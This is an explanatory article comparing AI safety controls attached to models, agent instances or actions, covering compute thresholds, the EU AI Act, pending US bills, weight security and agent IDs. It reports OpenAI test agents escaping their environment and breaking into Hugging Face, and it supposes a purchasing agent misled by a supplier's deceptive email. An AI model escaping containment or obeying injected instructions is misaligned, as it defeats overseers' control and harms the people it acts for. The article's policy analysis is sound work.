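# Whether AI safety controls should attach to models, agent instances or individual actions

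## What models, agent instances and actions are

An AI safety control is a rule or technical measure for preventing harm from AI systems. It can attach to a model, a running agent or a single action. For example, a government can require tests before a company releases a trained model, a supplier's website can turn away an AI agent that cannot show whom it works for, and a payment system can hold a large transfer until a person approves it. Researchers and lawmakers disagree about which of the three the main controls should attach to, and some would rather regulate companies or uses. Models, agents and actions differ widely in number, in how long they last and in who can stop them.

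### Models

A model is a trained AI system considered as a file of weights, before anyone runs it for a purpose. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. The organisation that trains a model is its developer. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

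Identity is fairly simple at the level of the model. Two deployments of the same weights are the same model even if they behave differently, as Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity*, a survey of ways to identify AI agents. The model stays the same until someone retrains it. Its usual identity document is a model card, in which the developer describes the training data, intended uses and test results. The card is only a disclosure and can't prove which model is running, because it has no cryptographic link to the weights in use.

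A file of weights does nothing by itself. Products such as ChatGPT surround the model with filters on what goes in and comes out, tools such as web browsing, and limits on what each account may do. In *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage gives the example of OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI first published several sets of test results for o3, because its performance varied with how much computing power it had for each answer. The company then used o3 in Deep Research, an agent with its own safety measures. The underlying model was the same throughout, but Brundage considers the number of *systems* close to arbitrary.

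### Agent instances

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a working definition of an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. An agent instance is one running copy of a model together with its instructions, tools, memory and credentials (the passwords and keys that give it access to other services).

A model and its instances are like a computer program and its running copies. If a user opens the same program twice, the operating system gives each copy its own process number, and the user can close one without affecting the other. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) draws this comparison and says that instances of one model may need different treatment because they can have different users and behave differently. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses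 aircraft as the comparison. A tail number identifies one particular Boeing 747 and leads to its maintenance history, while other records cover every 747. An instance can similarly go wrong on its own because of what its user told it, because an attacker hijacked it, or because it malfunctioned.

The boundary between instances is partly a matter of convention. The 2024 paper ties an instance to an initial user and a context window (the text a model can take into account at one time). By that definition, asking a chatbot to regenerate its answer creates a new instance. The 2025 definition adds tools and memory, which matter more for an agent that works for weeks. Neither definition ties an instance to a piece of hardware, since one chip can process requests from several instances together. Otsuka and colleagues also distinguish an agent's configuration (its standing instructions and the tools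 it may use) from the processes that run it. One configuration may run as thousands of processes at once.

Counting gets harder when agents start other agents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imaginary home assistant trying to fix a slow internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult a service built on another company's model, while a cluster of small, cheap agents built on yet another model inspects the router. It is unclear whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen. If an instance is a running copy, there are eighteen, but that count does not settle whether the copies pursue the same goal or who should answer for them. The scenario is fictional, but the paper also cites a real product, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, which can direct up to 100 sub-agents on one task.

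### Actions and principals

An action is a step by which an agent affects something outside itself, such as making a payment, sending an email or deleting a file. Agents also take many steps that are not actions in this sense, such as looking up a price. An agent's execution path is the ordered record of all the steps it has taken on a task.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes how such a path comes about. The language model chooses each step based on the task and what has happened so far. It may call a tool, hand work to another agent or do more reasoning, and the output feeds into later steps. No one fixes the sequence in advance, so the same agent can take different paths on two attempts at the same task. Kaptein et al. have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands.

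Since AI agents are not legal persons, someone else has to answer for their actions. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Otsuka and colleagues say that a principal grants the agent its authority, which should shrink each time one agent delegates to another. Arbel and colleagues call the tie between an action and a human principal "thin" identity, and treat it as the minimum the law needs. Their more demanding "thick" identity means sorting AI agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the agents themselves. A link to a principal need not be public, and Chan, Wei and colleagues add that it can be useful even where the principal is not fully responsible for what the agent did.

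The number of agent instances can far exceed the number of models, and the number of actions grows faster still. In July 2026 OpenAI ran hacking tests that launched tens of thousands of agents on several models. METR, an outside evaluation group, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of those agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files within roughly five days. That is close to 60 per agent, counting only posts to a single message board.

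To study ordinary commercial use, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sampled 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents. A tool call is a model's request to use a tool, so the sample includes steps that only read something. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering. About 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls, and tasks with many calls carry more weight in the sample, so these shares are rough and describe calls rather than agents. The study also shows that agent instances can be harder for a developer to observe than models or actions. Anthropic knows which model it is serving and can examine a single call, but it can't reliably group its customers' calls into agent sessions. It can follow a whole session in its own coding product, Claude Code.

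### A purchasing agent

Suppose a retailer with 40 shops wants AI agents to buy its routine supplies. It downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further to change its weights, using past orders. The retailer then runs 40 instances of a purchasing agent on the fine-tuned model, one for each shop. Each instance may place orders of up to $500 without human approval.

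Strictly, the example contains two models, because fine-tuning changed the weights of the one the retailer downloaded. All 40 instances run on the fine-tuned version. They have the same tools, perhaps a supplier catalogue, an order form and an email account, but each has its own login, memory of earlier purchases and instructions about what its shop needs. If a dishonest supplier sends a misleading email to one shop's instance, that instance may start ordering the wrong goods while the other 39 carry on as before. The actions are the orders, the cancellations and the emails to suppliers. Reading the catalogue is a step on the execution path, not an action.

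If each instance places 25 orders a day, the retailer's 40 instances place 1,000 a day and 365,000 a year. If 100 retailers use the same downloaded model this way, 4,000 instances place 36.5 million orders a year, and the original developer may not know that any of those instances exist. Because the $500 limit applies to each order separately, one retailer's 40 instances could spend $500,000 a day without any order reaching a person.

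The retailer is the principal, because the agents buy on its behalf. It is also the deployer, the organisation that puts a model or agent to use. If a software company ran the purchasing agents as a service, that company would be the deployer and the retailer would still be the principal. The company that trained the downloaded model is its developer, but the retailer could also count as a developer of the fine-tuned version, because it did some of the training.

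### Triggers, duties and enforcement points

"Regulating models" can mean several things. It can mean that a law applies only when a model has some property, that the company which trained the model owes certain duties, or that an official can stop the model's release. These correspond to separate questions:

- What triggers the rule?
- Who owes the duty?
- Where is the enforcement point, meaning the place where a control can refuse?

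*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) distinguishes what triggers a law from what the law requires. One common trigger is a compute threshold, set as a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The paper describes a possible statute that would cover any developer that had trained at least one model with 10^26 operations. The developer's duties could extend beyond that model to its conduct in general, including its precautions against sabotage by its own staff. A trigger can also be a fact about the company, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

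The European Union's AI Act applies different tests to models and systems. It identifies the most capable general-purpose models by a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, though authorities can also designate models below it because of their capabilities, as the think tank Third Way explains. Whether a system is "high-risk" depends largely on its intended use. An agent that decides who gets a place on a vocational course would fall into one of the Act's listed areas, while one that orders paper bags for a shop would not. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains how the Act divides duties among the provider of the model, the provider of the system built on it and the deployer. A retailer that builds its own agent on another company's model could be both system provider and deployer. In June 2026 the EU adopted amendments postponing the high-risk duties to December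 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Recent American proposals also attach controls to more than one kind of object. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that House members introduced in July 2026, covers the most advanced models but varies its requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A Senate draft under negotiation that September would have placed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block the release of unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These duties do not block anything by themselves. An incident report, for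 example, is filed too late to prevent the incident it describes.

Four hypothetical rules show how the answers can vary for the retailer. One uses an agent ID, a verifiable credential that links an instance to facts such as its principal.

| Rule | Trigger | Who owes the duty | Enforcement point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test powerful models before release | Model: operations used in training | Developer of the downloaded model | Release decision |
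| Purchasing agents must show an agent ID | Instance: ability to spend money | Retailer, as deployer | Supplier's login |
| A person must approve orders above $500 | Action: size of the order | Retailer, as principal | Retailer's payment system |
| A person must approve every order by an agent built on a powerful model | Model: operations used in training | Retailer, as deployer | Retailer's payment system |

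Under the last rule, a model is the trigger, a company holds the duty, and the payment system can block a single action. Calling the rule "model-based" would be misleading because the label describes only the trigger, not who holds the duty or what can be blocked.

The retailer also has to choose an enforcement point for the $500 limit. Writing the limit into each agent's instructions would make larger orders less likely, but Kaptein and colleagues point out that an instruction cannot stop an agent that goes ahead anyway. An action check, a test that software applies before an order takes effect, can block the order. The retailer could put one in its payment system, and a supplier or a bank could run its own with the same trigger.

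### Copying, modification and composition

Copying means storing or running the same weights in another place, or starting another instance with the same configuration. A control that stops one copy leaves the others running. Modification means changing a model's weights or an instance's instructions, tools or memory, so what is running may no longer be what somebody examined and approved. Composition means combining models, agents or actions so that the whole does what no part does alone. Each part may then pass a control separately, as three $400 orders would where one order for $1,200 would have gone to a person for review.

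## The case for controlling the model

Supporters of model-level controls want to act while one company still holds every copy of a model's weights. At that stage nobody else can have altered the model or built agents on it, and a single decision not to release it prevents anyone else from doing so. After release, anyone trying to prevent harm has to find each use separately.

### Why start with the model

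Training gives a model the abilities that worry legislators most. If a criminal gives the same instructions, tools and passwords to a weak model and a strong one, only the strong one may find an unknown flaw in a bank's software. The tools matter too, because a model can't attack anything without an internet connection, but almost anyone can get them, whereas strong models are scarce.

Some harms also involve no action that a later control could catch. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk partly by what a model might do, such as giving help, unavailable from public sources, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. Such help might be a few pages of text, with no payment or order for a bank or supplier to notice, and the reader can do everything else by hand. A filter on the developer's servers may block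 the answer, but not when someone runs the model's weights elsewhere.

Few companies can train the most capable models. The bill's top tier covers developers that have revenues above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. A regulator could know every such company by name, visit its offices and read its test results. The numbers are much larger downstream. In the purchasing example, 100 retailers use one developer's model in 4,000 agents, which handle 36.5 million orders a year.

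The same breadth means the control also stops harmless uses. If a government blocks a model because its virology capabilities are too advanced, a retailer can't use it to order paper bags either. The argument also assumes that tests can reveal a danger before release and that the weights stay where the developer put them. Theft, open release and distillation all threaten the second assumption.

### Compute thresholds

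A law on dangerous models has to define which models it covers, preferably before anyone has finished training them. Compute thresholds are popular because a developer can estimate the figure from its plans. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or 1.02 × 10^26. This is slightly above the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26. The EU's threshold is a tenth of that, at 10^25.

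The July text of the FRONTIER Act counts the computing operations used in the first training run, plus those used in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer, toward its threshold. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, neither stage would reach the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model on that scale, so it can come under the law before the model exists.

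### What a threshold misses

The number of operations used to train a model is only a proxy for its ability, and the proxy has become worse since developers began to rely on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, shows that a small model can come close to a large one in a particular skill. OpenAI reported that o1-mini scored 70.0% on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students. The larger o1 scored 74.4%, and o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored 44.6%. OpenAI had put o1-mini through the same reinforcement learning process as o1. It did not publish the number of operations for either model, so outsiders can't say where they fall relative to any legal threshold.

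The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem by counting reinforcement learning towards the total computation. The recitals of the EU's AI Act similarly count computation used to enhance a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. But an operation in reinforcement learning may add much more skill in mathematics or hacking than one in the initial training run, so two models with equal totals can differ a good deal in these skills.

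Neither the bill nor the EU Act counts the computation used to run a model after training. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per weight, so a model with 1 trillion weights that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses about 2 × 10^15 operations. If it writes 100,000 tokens, it uses a hundred times as many and may do much better on hard problems. The total counted under the bill or the Act is the same in both cases. OpenAI had several sets of test results for o3, a single model, because performance varies with the amount of computation used to answer.

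Defenders of thresholds reasonably reply that a threshold only decides who has to run tests. The tests measure what the model can do, and developers can let the model use plenty of computing power for each answer. If a harmless model falls above the threshold, its developer just has to do some testing and paperwork. The o1-mini example also has limited scope, because OpenAI found the model much weaker on factual knowledge outside science and mathematics. Dangers that depend on broad knowledge may be more closely tied to model size than exam scores are.

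That reply does not address dangerous models below the threshold. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the threshold at least every two years, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware, but could only raise it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. The main duties also apply to each "frontier model", so a company already under the law could release a small, capable model without having to report on it.

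The EU can partly remedy this by designating models below the threshold because of their capabilities. The Trump administration has tried measuring capability directly. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* describes an instruction to several agencies to set up a classified process by 1 August 2026 for benchmarking models' hacking abilities and deciding which systems are "covered frontier models". A secret test is harder for developers to train towards, but its results are also harder for them to predict or dispute. Because the test covers only hacking, it could miss a model with dangerous biological knowledge.

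Compute seems useful as an early filter but too weak to be the only one. A sensible statute would let the regulator lower the compute threshold and add individual models based on evidence of what they can do.

### Testing before release

Under the July FRONTIER text, a large developer would first write and publish a "frontier AI framework" that states which capabilities it would treat as potentially catastrophic and how it checks for them. It would then assess each frontier model against its own thresholds and use the results to decide whether to deploy the model and whether to use it internally. It would publish a report of the results before or at deployment. An outside auditor would check every year whether the company had followed its framework.

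An auditor of that kind could find that a developer fully complies with a weak framework. For the largest developers, the July bill therefore adds "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would judge whether the precautions are good enough. They would have access to unredacted records and report to the government at least every six months. The Under Secretary would license these verifiers, rather than the developers, and could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions and it had not warned of the problem.

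The verifiers would judge precautions sufficient if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected loss of $10 billion, so it would pass if the verifier accepted a forecast of $11 billion in benefits. Both numbers would be very uncertain, and the developer would know the most about the benefits and have the most to gain from a high estimate. The developer also hires its verifier, although the bill requires conflict-of-interest rules.

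The discussion draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Models would have to meet government safety standards. Companies would no longer choose their own inspectors, but the government would need enough skilled evaluators to keep up with several laboratories at once.

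### Licensing and the power to block a release

A duty to test leaves the release decision with the developer, whereas a licensing system requires the government's approval first. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. Political support then faded, and legislators came to favor published safety frameworks. Some interest survived in Congress. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, calls for a plan that would recommend certification procedures and licensing requirements based on test results, according to the text on congress.wiki.

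Congress has three substantial proposals before it. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four co-sponsors on 23 July 2026, and it was referred to two House committees that day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the bill took over the frontier-model provisions of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Trahan has since published a revision, which Obernolte has not formally joined. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, is still a discussion draft, but it is the only one of the three with formal backing from both parties. Pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably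 have to introduce all three in the next Congress.

Hashim and colleagues find that under all three proposals, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. MONITOR goes furthest on licensing and would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. SAFE would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards.

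| Law or proposal | Who tests | Approval needed before release? | Power to stop a model | Use inside the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developer, plus licensed verifiers for the largest companies | No, but the developer must publish a report | Temporary emergency orders | Risk summaries, verifiers' assessments and emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes | Government can refuse approval | Approval is for release |
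| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Model must meet government standards | Commerce Secretary can block release or order a halt | Tests before internal deployment |
| EU AI Act | Developer; the European Commission can also evaluate | No | Commission can demand restriction, withdrawal or recall | Largely outside the Act |

Under the July FRONTIER text, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This registration duty differs from a licence because the government would not judge the model before accepting the statement, which covers matters such as ownership, addresses and contact people. The penalty for failing to file would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is about 1% of annual AI spending for a company that spends $1 billion on AI over three years.

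Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's approval rule as effectively a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach. On this view, the United States already has licensing in practice. The classified benchmark gives the government a way to single out models, and the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat a request to wait as an order.

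The comparison with a licence fairly describes the pressure on companies, but the current commitments are voluntary. Unlike them, a statute would set criteria, name the official who decides and let a refused company appeal. But legislation could instead reduce control. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today.

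### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act imposes binding duties on model providers but doesn't require them to get their models approved. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-weight models are exempt from some of these duties. Once a model meets the threshold of 10^25 operations used in training, or its developer knows that it will, the developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission.

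Article 55 adds duties for these larger models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The Commission can run its own evaluations and demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers, a year after the duties began. A European official can take a hosted model off the market after release, whereas MONITOR would have an American official decide before release. The difference is large for an open-weight model, because withdrawing it does not delete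 the copies people have already downloaded.

### Keeping the weights secure

A release decision means little if someone has already stolen the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identified 38 ways to attack them and proposed five security levels, according to the attacker that a laboratory could probably withstand:

| Level | Attacker the laboratory can withstand |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
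| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

RAND's recommendations included keeping copies of the model on a small number of tightly controlled systems, giving fewer people access, and preparing for disloyal employees. RAND concluded that protecting against the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years.

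Laboratories have since adopted some of these measures. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stronger protections, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. The company aimed them mainly at non-state attackers and did not claim to be able to stop the most sophisticated ones. Attackers at the top of RAND's scale, who are best able to run a stolen frontier model, may therefore still be able to steal one.

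The July FRONTIER text would require a large developer to describe in its framework how it protects non-public weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The text doesn't specify a security level. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements for frameworks, so the standard would depend on that regulation. A developer that had good reason to believe someone had gained unauthorised access to its weights would have 72 hours to report it. The report might help investigators find the thief, but ordering the developer to act could not recover the weights.

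### Shutting down a hosted model

If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can refuse requests to it. The developer can close one customer's account, withdraw one version of the model or turn off the model for everyone. If the 100 retailers in the purchasing example used a hosted model, turning it off would stop all 4,000 agents, including any that a dishonest supplier had misled. It would also stop about 100,000 mostly legitimate orders a day. With an open-weight model, the retailers could keep running their agents, and the developer might not know whom to contact.

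Some legislators want to make such shutdowns compulsory. In October 2026 Brett Guthrie, the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, explains how a shutdown order might work.

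The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could be based on a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

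Some warnings would come from verifiers, who would have 72 hours to refer a model to the Secretary after deciding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill relies on the company being able to carry out the order. Its list of framework contents includes responding to critical safety incidents, which include loss of control over a model, but has no separate item for a tested shutdown procedure. A company might need one to act quickly, particularly if copies of the model ran on several cloud providers' machines or if hospitals depended on the service.

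### Who holds the power to refuse

The main political objection to licensing is that it gives the executive branch power over a few very important companies. An administration could approve a friendly company's model in a week and delay a critic's for months. Officials might never have to admit why, because the evidence about a dangerous model is often secret for good reasons.

The July FRONTIER Act would concentrate a lot of authority in one office. Its Under Secretary would write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, license the verifiers, receive incident reports and raise the thresholds. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation, unlike the department's other under secretaries. Congress could fix this with one sentence, and the post says it is probably a drafting quirk,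 because an earlier draft gave similar work to a director whom the Secretary appoints.

Supporters of a blocking power can point to the limits on the emergency orders. The Secretary would have to state the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive every order. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order. The developer could then go to court. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. A law of this kind could leave the executive with less freedom than informal pressure does.

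These safeguards transfer only partly to licensing. An official must act and explain why before an emergency order can make a model unavailable, but under licensing an official can keep a model unavailable just by delaying the decision. A licensing law would need a deadline for decisions, written reasons and quick judicial review to give a developer similar protection. Even then, a court would have trouble second-guessing a technical judgement about risk.

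Independent verifiers could spread some of the power. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, praised the idea of truly independent monitors inside AI companies, and both MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on verification organisations outside government. The SAFE draft would give the state a larger role by letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal AI testing body, require companies to limit growth in their models' capabilities or in the resources used to develop them. That power could slow a dangerous race between laboratories, but it could also determine which laboratory wins.

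States are another check, but only on a federal regulator that is too lax. None of the three current proposals displaces stronger state laws, so California could set stricter rules than the federal government, but it could not allow the release of a model that the federal government had blocked. The July FRONTIER text would have stopped states from adding their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and the Senate draft that Stan described in September would also have overridden state AI laws.

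The danger of abuse is therefore a stronger argument against open-ended licensing than against short orders with court review. But short orders depend on someone noticing an imminent danger, and an order to the developer comes too late if the developer has already published the weights.

### Models that never leave the company

A release licence does not cover a model that its developer never releases. A company can use such a model to write software, run experiments and help train its successor, often with access to the company's own computers. Harm can also come from testing. A rule about release would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from getting out of the test environment during hacking tests in July 2026 and breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

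The incident has shaped the American bills. In the sponsors' announcement of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte), Representative Erin Houchin cited a model that had escaped its developer's test environment that week. A month later, another co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was seeking to add language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs also complained of models that break out of tests and hack other companies.

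Under the July FRONTIER text, a large developer would have to explain in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally. It would also normally send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. Verifiers would assess those risks at the largest companies, and emergency orders could stop internal use or development. However, the public report on a new model would be due only when the developer made the model available to others.

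MONITOR's approval requirement applies to release, so by itself it would not cover a model used only internally. The EU Act also mostly excludes such models. Its duties apply when a provider places a model on the market, and a recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

SAFE has the strongest provisions here. CAISI would test models before internal deployment and could require companies to keep a specified level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret the oversight provision as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the tests would probably begin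 in mid-2028.

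## The case for identifying and registering agents

Blocking a model's release or shutting it down affects everyone who uses it. Supporters of agent-level controls point out that harm often comes from one running agent with particular tools, credentials and instructions. If a retailer runs 40 purchasing agents and its suppliers can tell them apart, the suppliers can turn away one that a dishonest email has misled and keep serving the rest. The suppliers also know which company to ask about orders the misled agent has already placed.

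### Why someone has to answer for an agent

Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a company rushing to launch a purchasing agent. Its engineers let the agent use an existing account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has awarded contracts without competition, renewed others at outdated prices and changed a supplier's bank details. No specific person was responsible for the agent, and the evidence is a mix of chat records, prompt fragments and tool logs. Reusing an account is a tempting shortcut, but if other software uses the same account, the logs may not show which program did what.

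Outsiders have a harder time than the company's own auditors finding out who is responsible for an agent. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026), discusses a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, which an AI agent passes if it can turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. To do this, it might sign supply contracts, rent warehouse space and hire people. If it fails to pay a supplier, the supplier can sue only after finding out who owes the money. The shopping agents of mid-2025 needed the user to enter a name and card details for each purchase, so the seller had a name, but an agent that works alone for days may not provide one.

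Websites need to know who is behind an agent for more immediate reasons. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues describe an agent that recommends products and media, malfunctions, and starts spamming discussion forums and overloading other services. Each service can cancel the agent's login, but the agent can move on to another service. If the agent used the same ID everywhere, several services could report it to its deployer, which could investigate and shut it down.

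Ordinary logins are a poor way to identify agents. Many services use OAuth tokens, which let software act on a person's account without the password. Chan and colleagues explain in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that a token works at only one service, so it can't link an agent's behaviour there with its behaviour elsewhere. It also doesn't connect a sub-agent with the agent that started it. Internet addresses are also poor identifiers, because they can change and several users can share one.

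### How an agent ID works

The 2024 proposal from Chan and colleagues defines an ID as an identifier plus a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string in two parts: every instance of a system shares the first part, and the second belongs to one instance. Attributes are any facts that another party might want to know, such as past incidents. An ID for the agent that buys supplies for the retailer's shop 17 might look like this:

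| Field | Entry | Who can vouch for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifier | purchasing-system:shop-17 | Retailer |
| Principal | The retailer's legal name and company number | A third party that has checked company records |
| Permissions | Order routine supplies, up to $500 an order | Retailer |
| Underlying model | The fine-tuned model, with a link to the original's model card | Retailer, for the fine-tuning; developer, for the card |
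| Parent agent | None | Retailer |
| Expiry | Midnight tonight | Retailer |

The retailer runs its own agents, so it would issue an ID whenever it started an instance. If a software company ran the agents as a service, that company would normally issue the IDs. The issuer signs each ID with a private key, which is a secret number, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A trusted third party, like those that issue certificates for secure websites, confirms that the public key belongs to the issuer.

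When the agent logs in to a supplier's website, the supplier's software could then:

1. check the signature, which shows that the retailer wrote the ID and that nobody has altered it since
2. check that the ID has not expired and that the retailer has not revoked it
3. send the agent a random number to sign with a key that only this instance holds, so that an impostor can't simply copy the ID
4. compare what the agent is asking for with its permissions.

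A bank could run the same checks before making a payment. These checks address the attacks that Chan and colleagues list: altering an ID in transit, forging one, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. They fail if someone steals the instance's key. A retailer might then have to explain orders it never placed, so the paper recommends that investigators not rely on an ID alone.

A valid signature also shows only who made a statement, and the statement may be false or out of date. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card, the document describing its risks and tests. An ID linking to that card would have passed every check even though the card described an earlier version. The supplier in the example would also need another way to detect changes made to the agent after the retailer issued its ID.

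### Passing authority to a sub-agent

Suppose shop 17's agent starts a sub-agent to compare delivery prices. The parent agent can issue it an ID that links to the parent's own, lets it ask for quotes but not place orders, and expires no later than the parent's. A supplier that receives a request from the sub-agent can follow the chain back to the parent and the retailer. It should reject the request if any ID in the chain grants more authority than the one above it.

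These links could also help the police. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent starts many sub-agents, perhaps with several deployers, to make scam phone calls. The phone company records each sub-agent's ID, and investigators follow the links to the original agent and its user. They concede that the police could probably find the user anyway through internet service providers, so in this case IDs would mainly save time.

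A user can break the chain by copying the text of one agent's session into a new instance. A deployer may also be unable to tell that a user's own software is combining the outputs of two of the deployer's instances. Chan and colleagues note that a deployer could look for similar inputs across a user's instances, but they consider this invasive and suitable only for high-stakes uses.

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), a US discussion draft from June, would also set a legal rule on delegation, covering agents that act for people on large online platforms. An agent could not pass its authority to another company's AI system unless the user had given specific permission and could withdraw it. The second system would owe the user the same duties as the first. If an agent handed a hotel booking to a travel company's agent, for example, the second agent could not use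 the user's data for advertising.

### Revocation

The retailer can revoke an agent's ID by adding it to a list of cancelled IDs that suppliers check, or it can issue short-lived IDs and refuse to renew them. Short-lived IDs limit the damage a misled agent can do if a supplier never checks the list. An agent that places 25 orders of $500 a day could spend $12,500 before a 24-hour ID expires, but only about $500 before a one-hour ID does. Short-lived IDs also make more work for the retailer, and if its issuing system fails, all 40 agents soon lose access.

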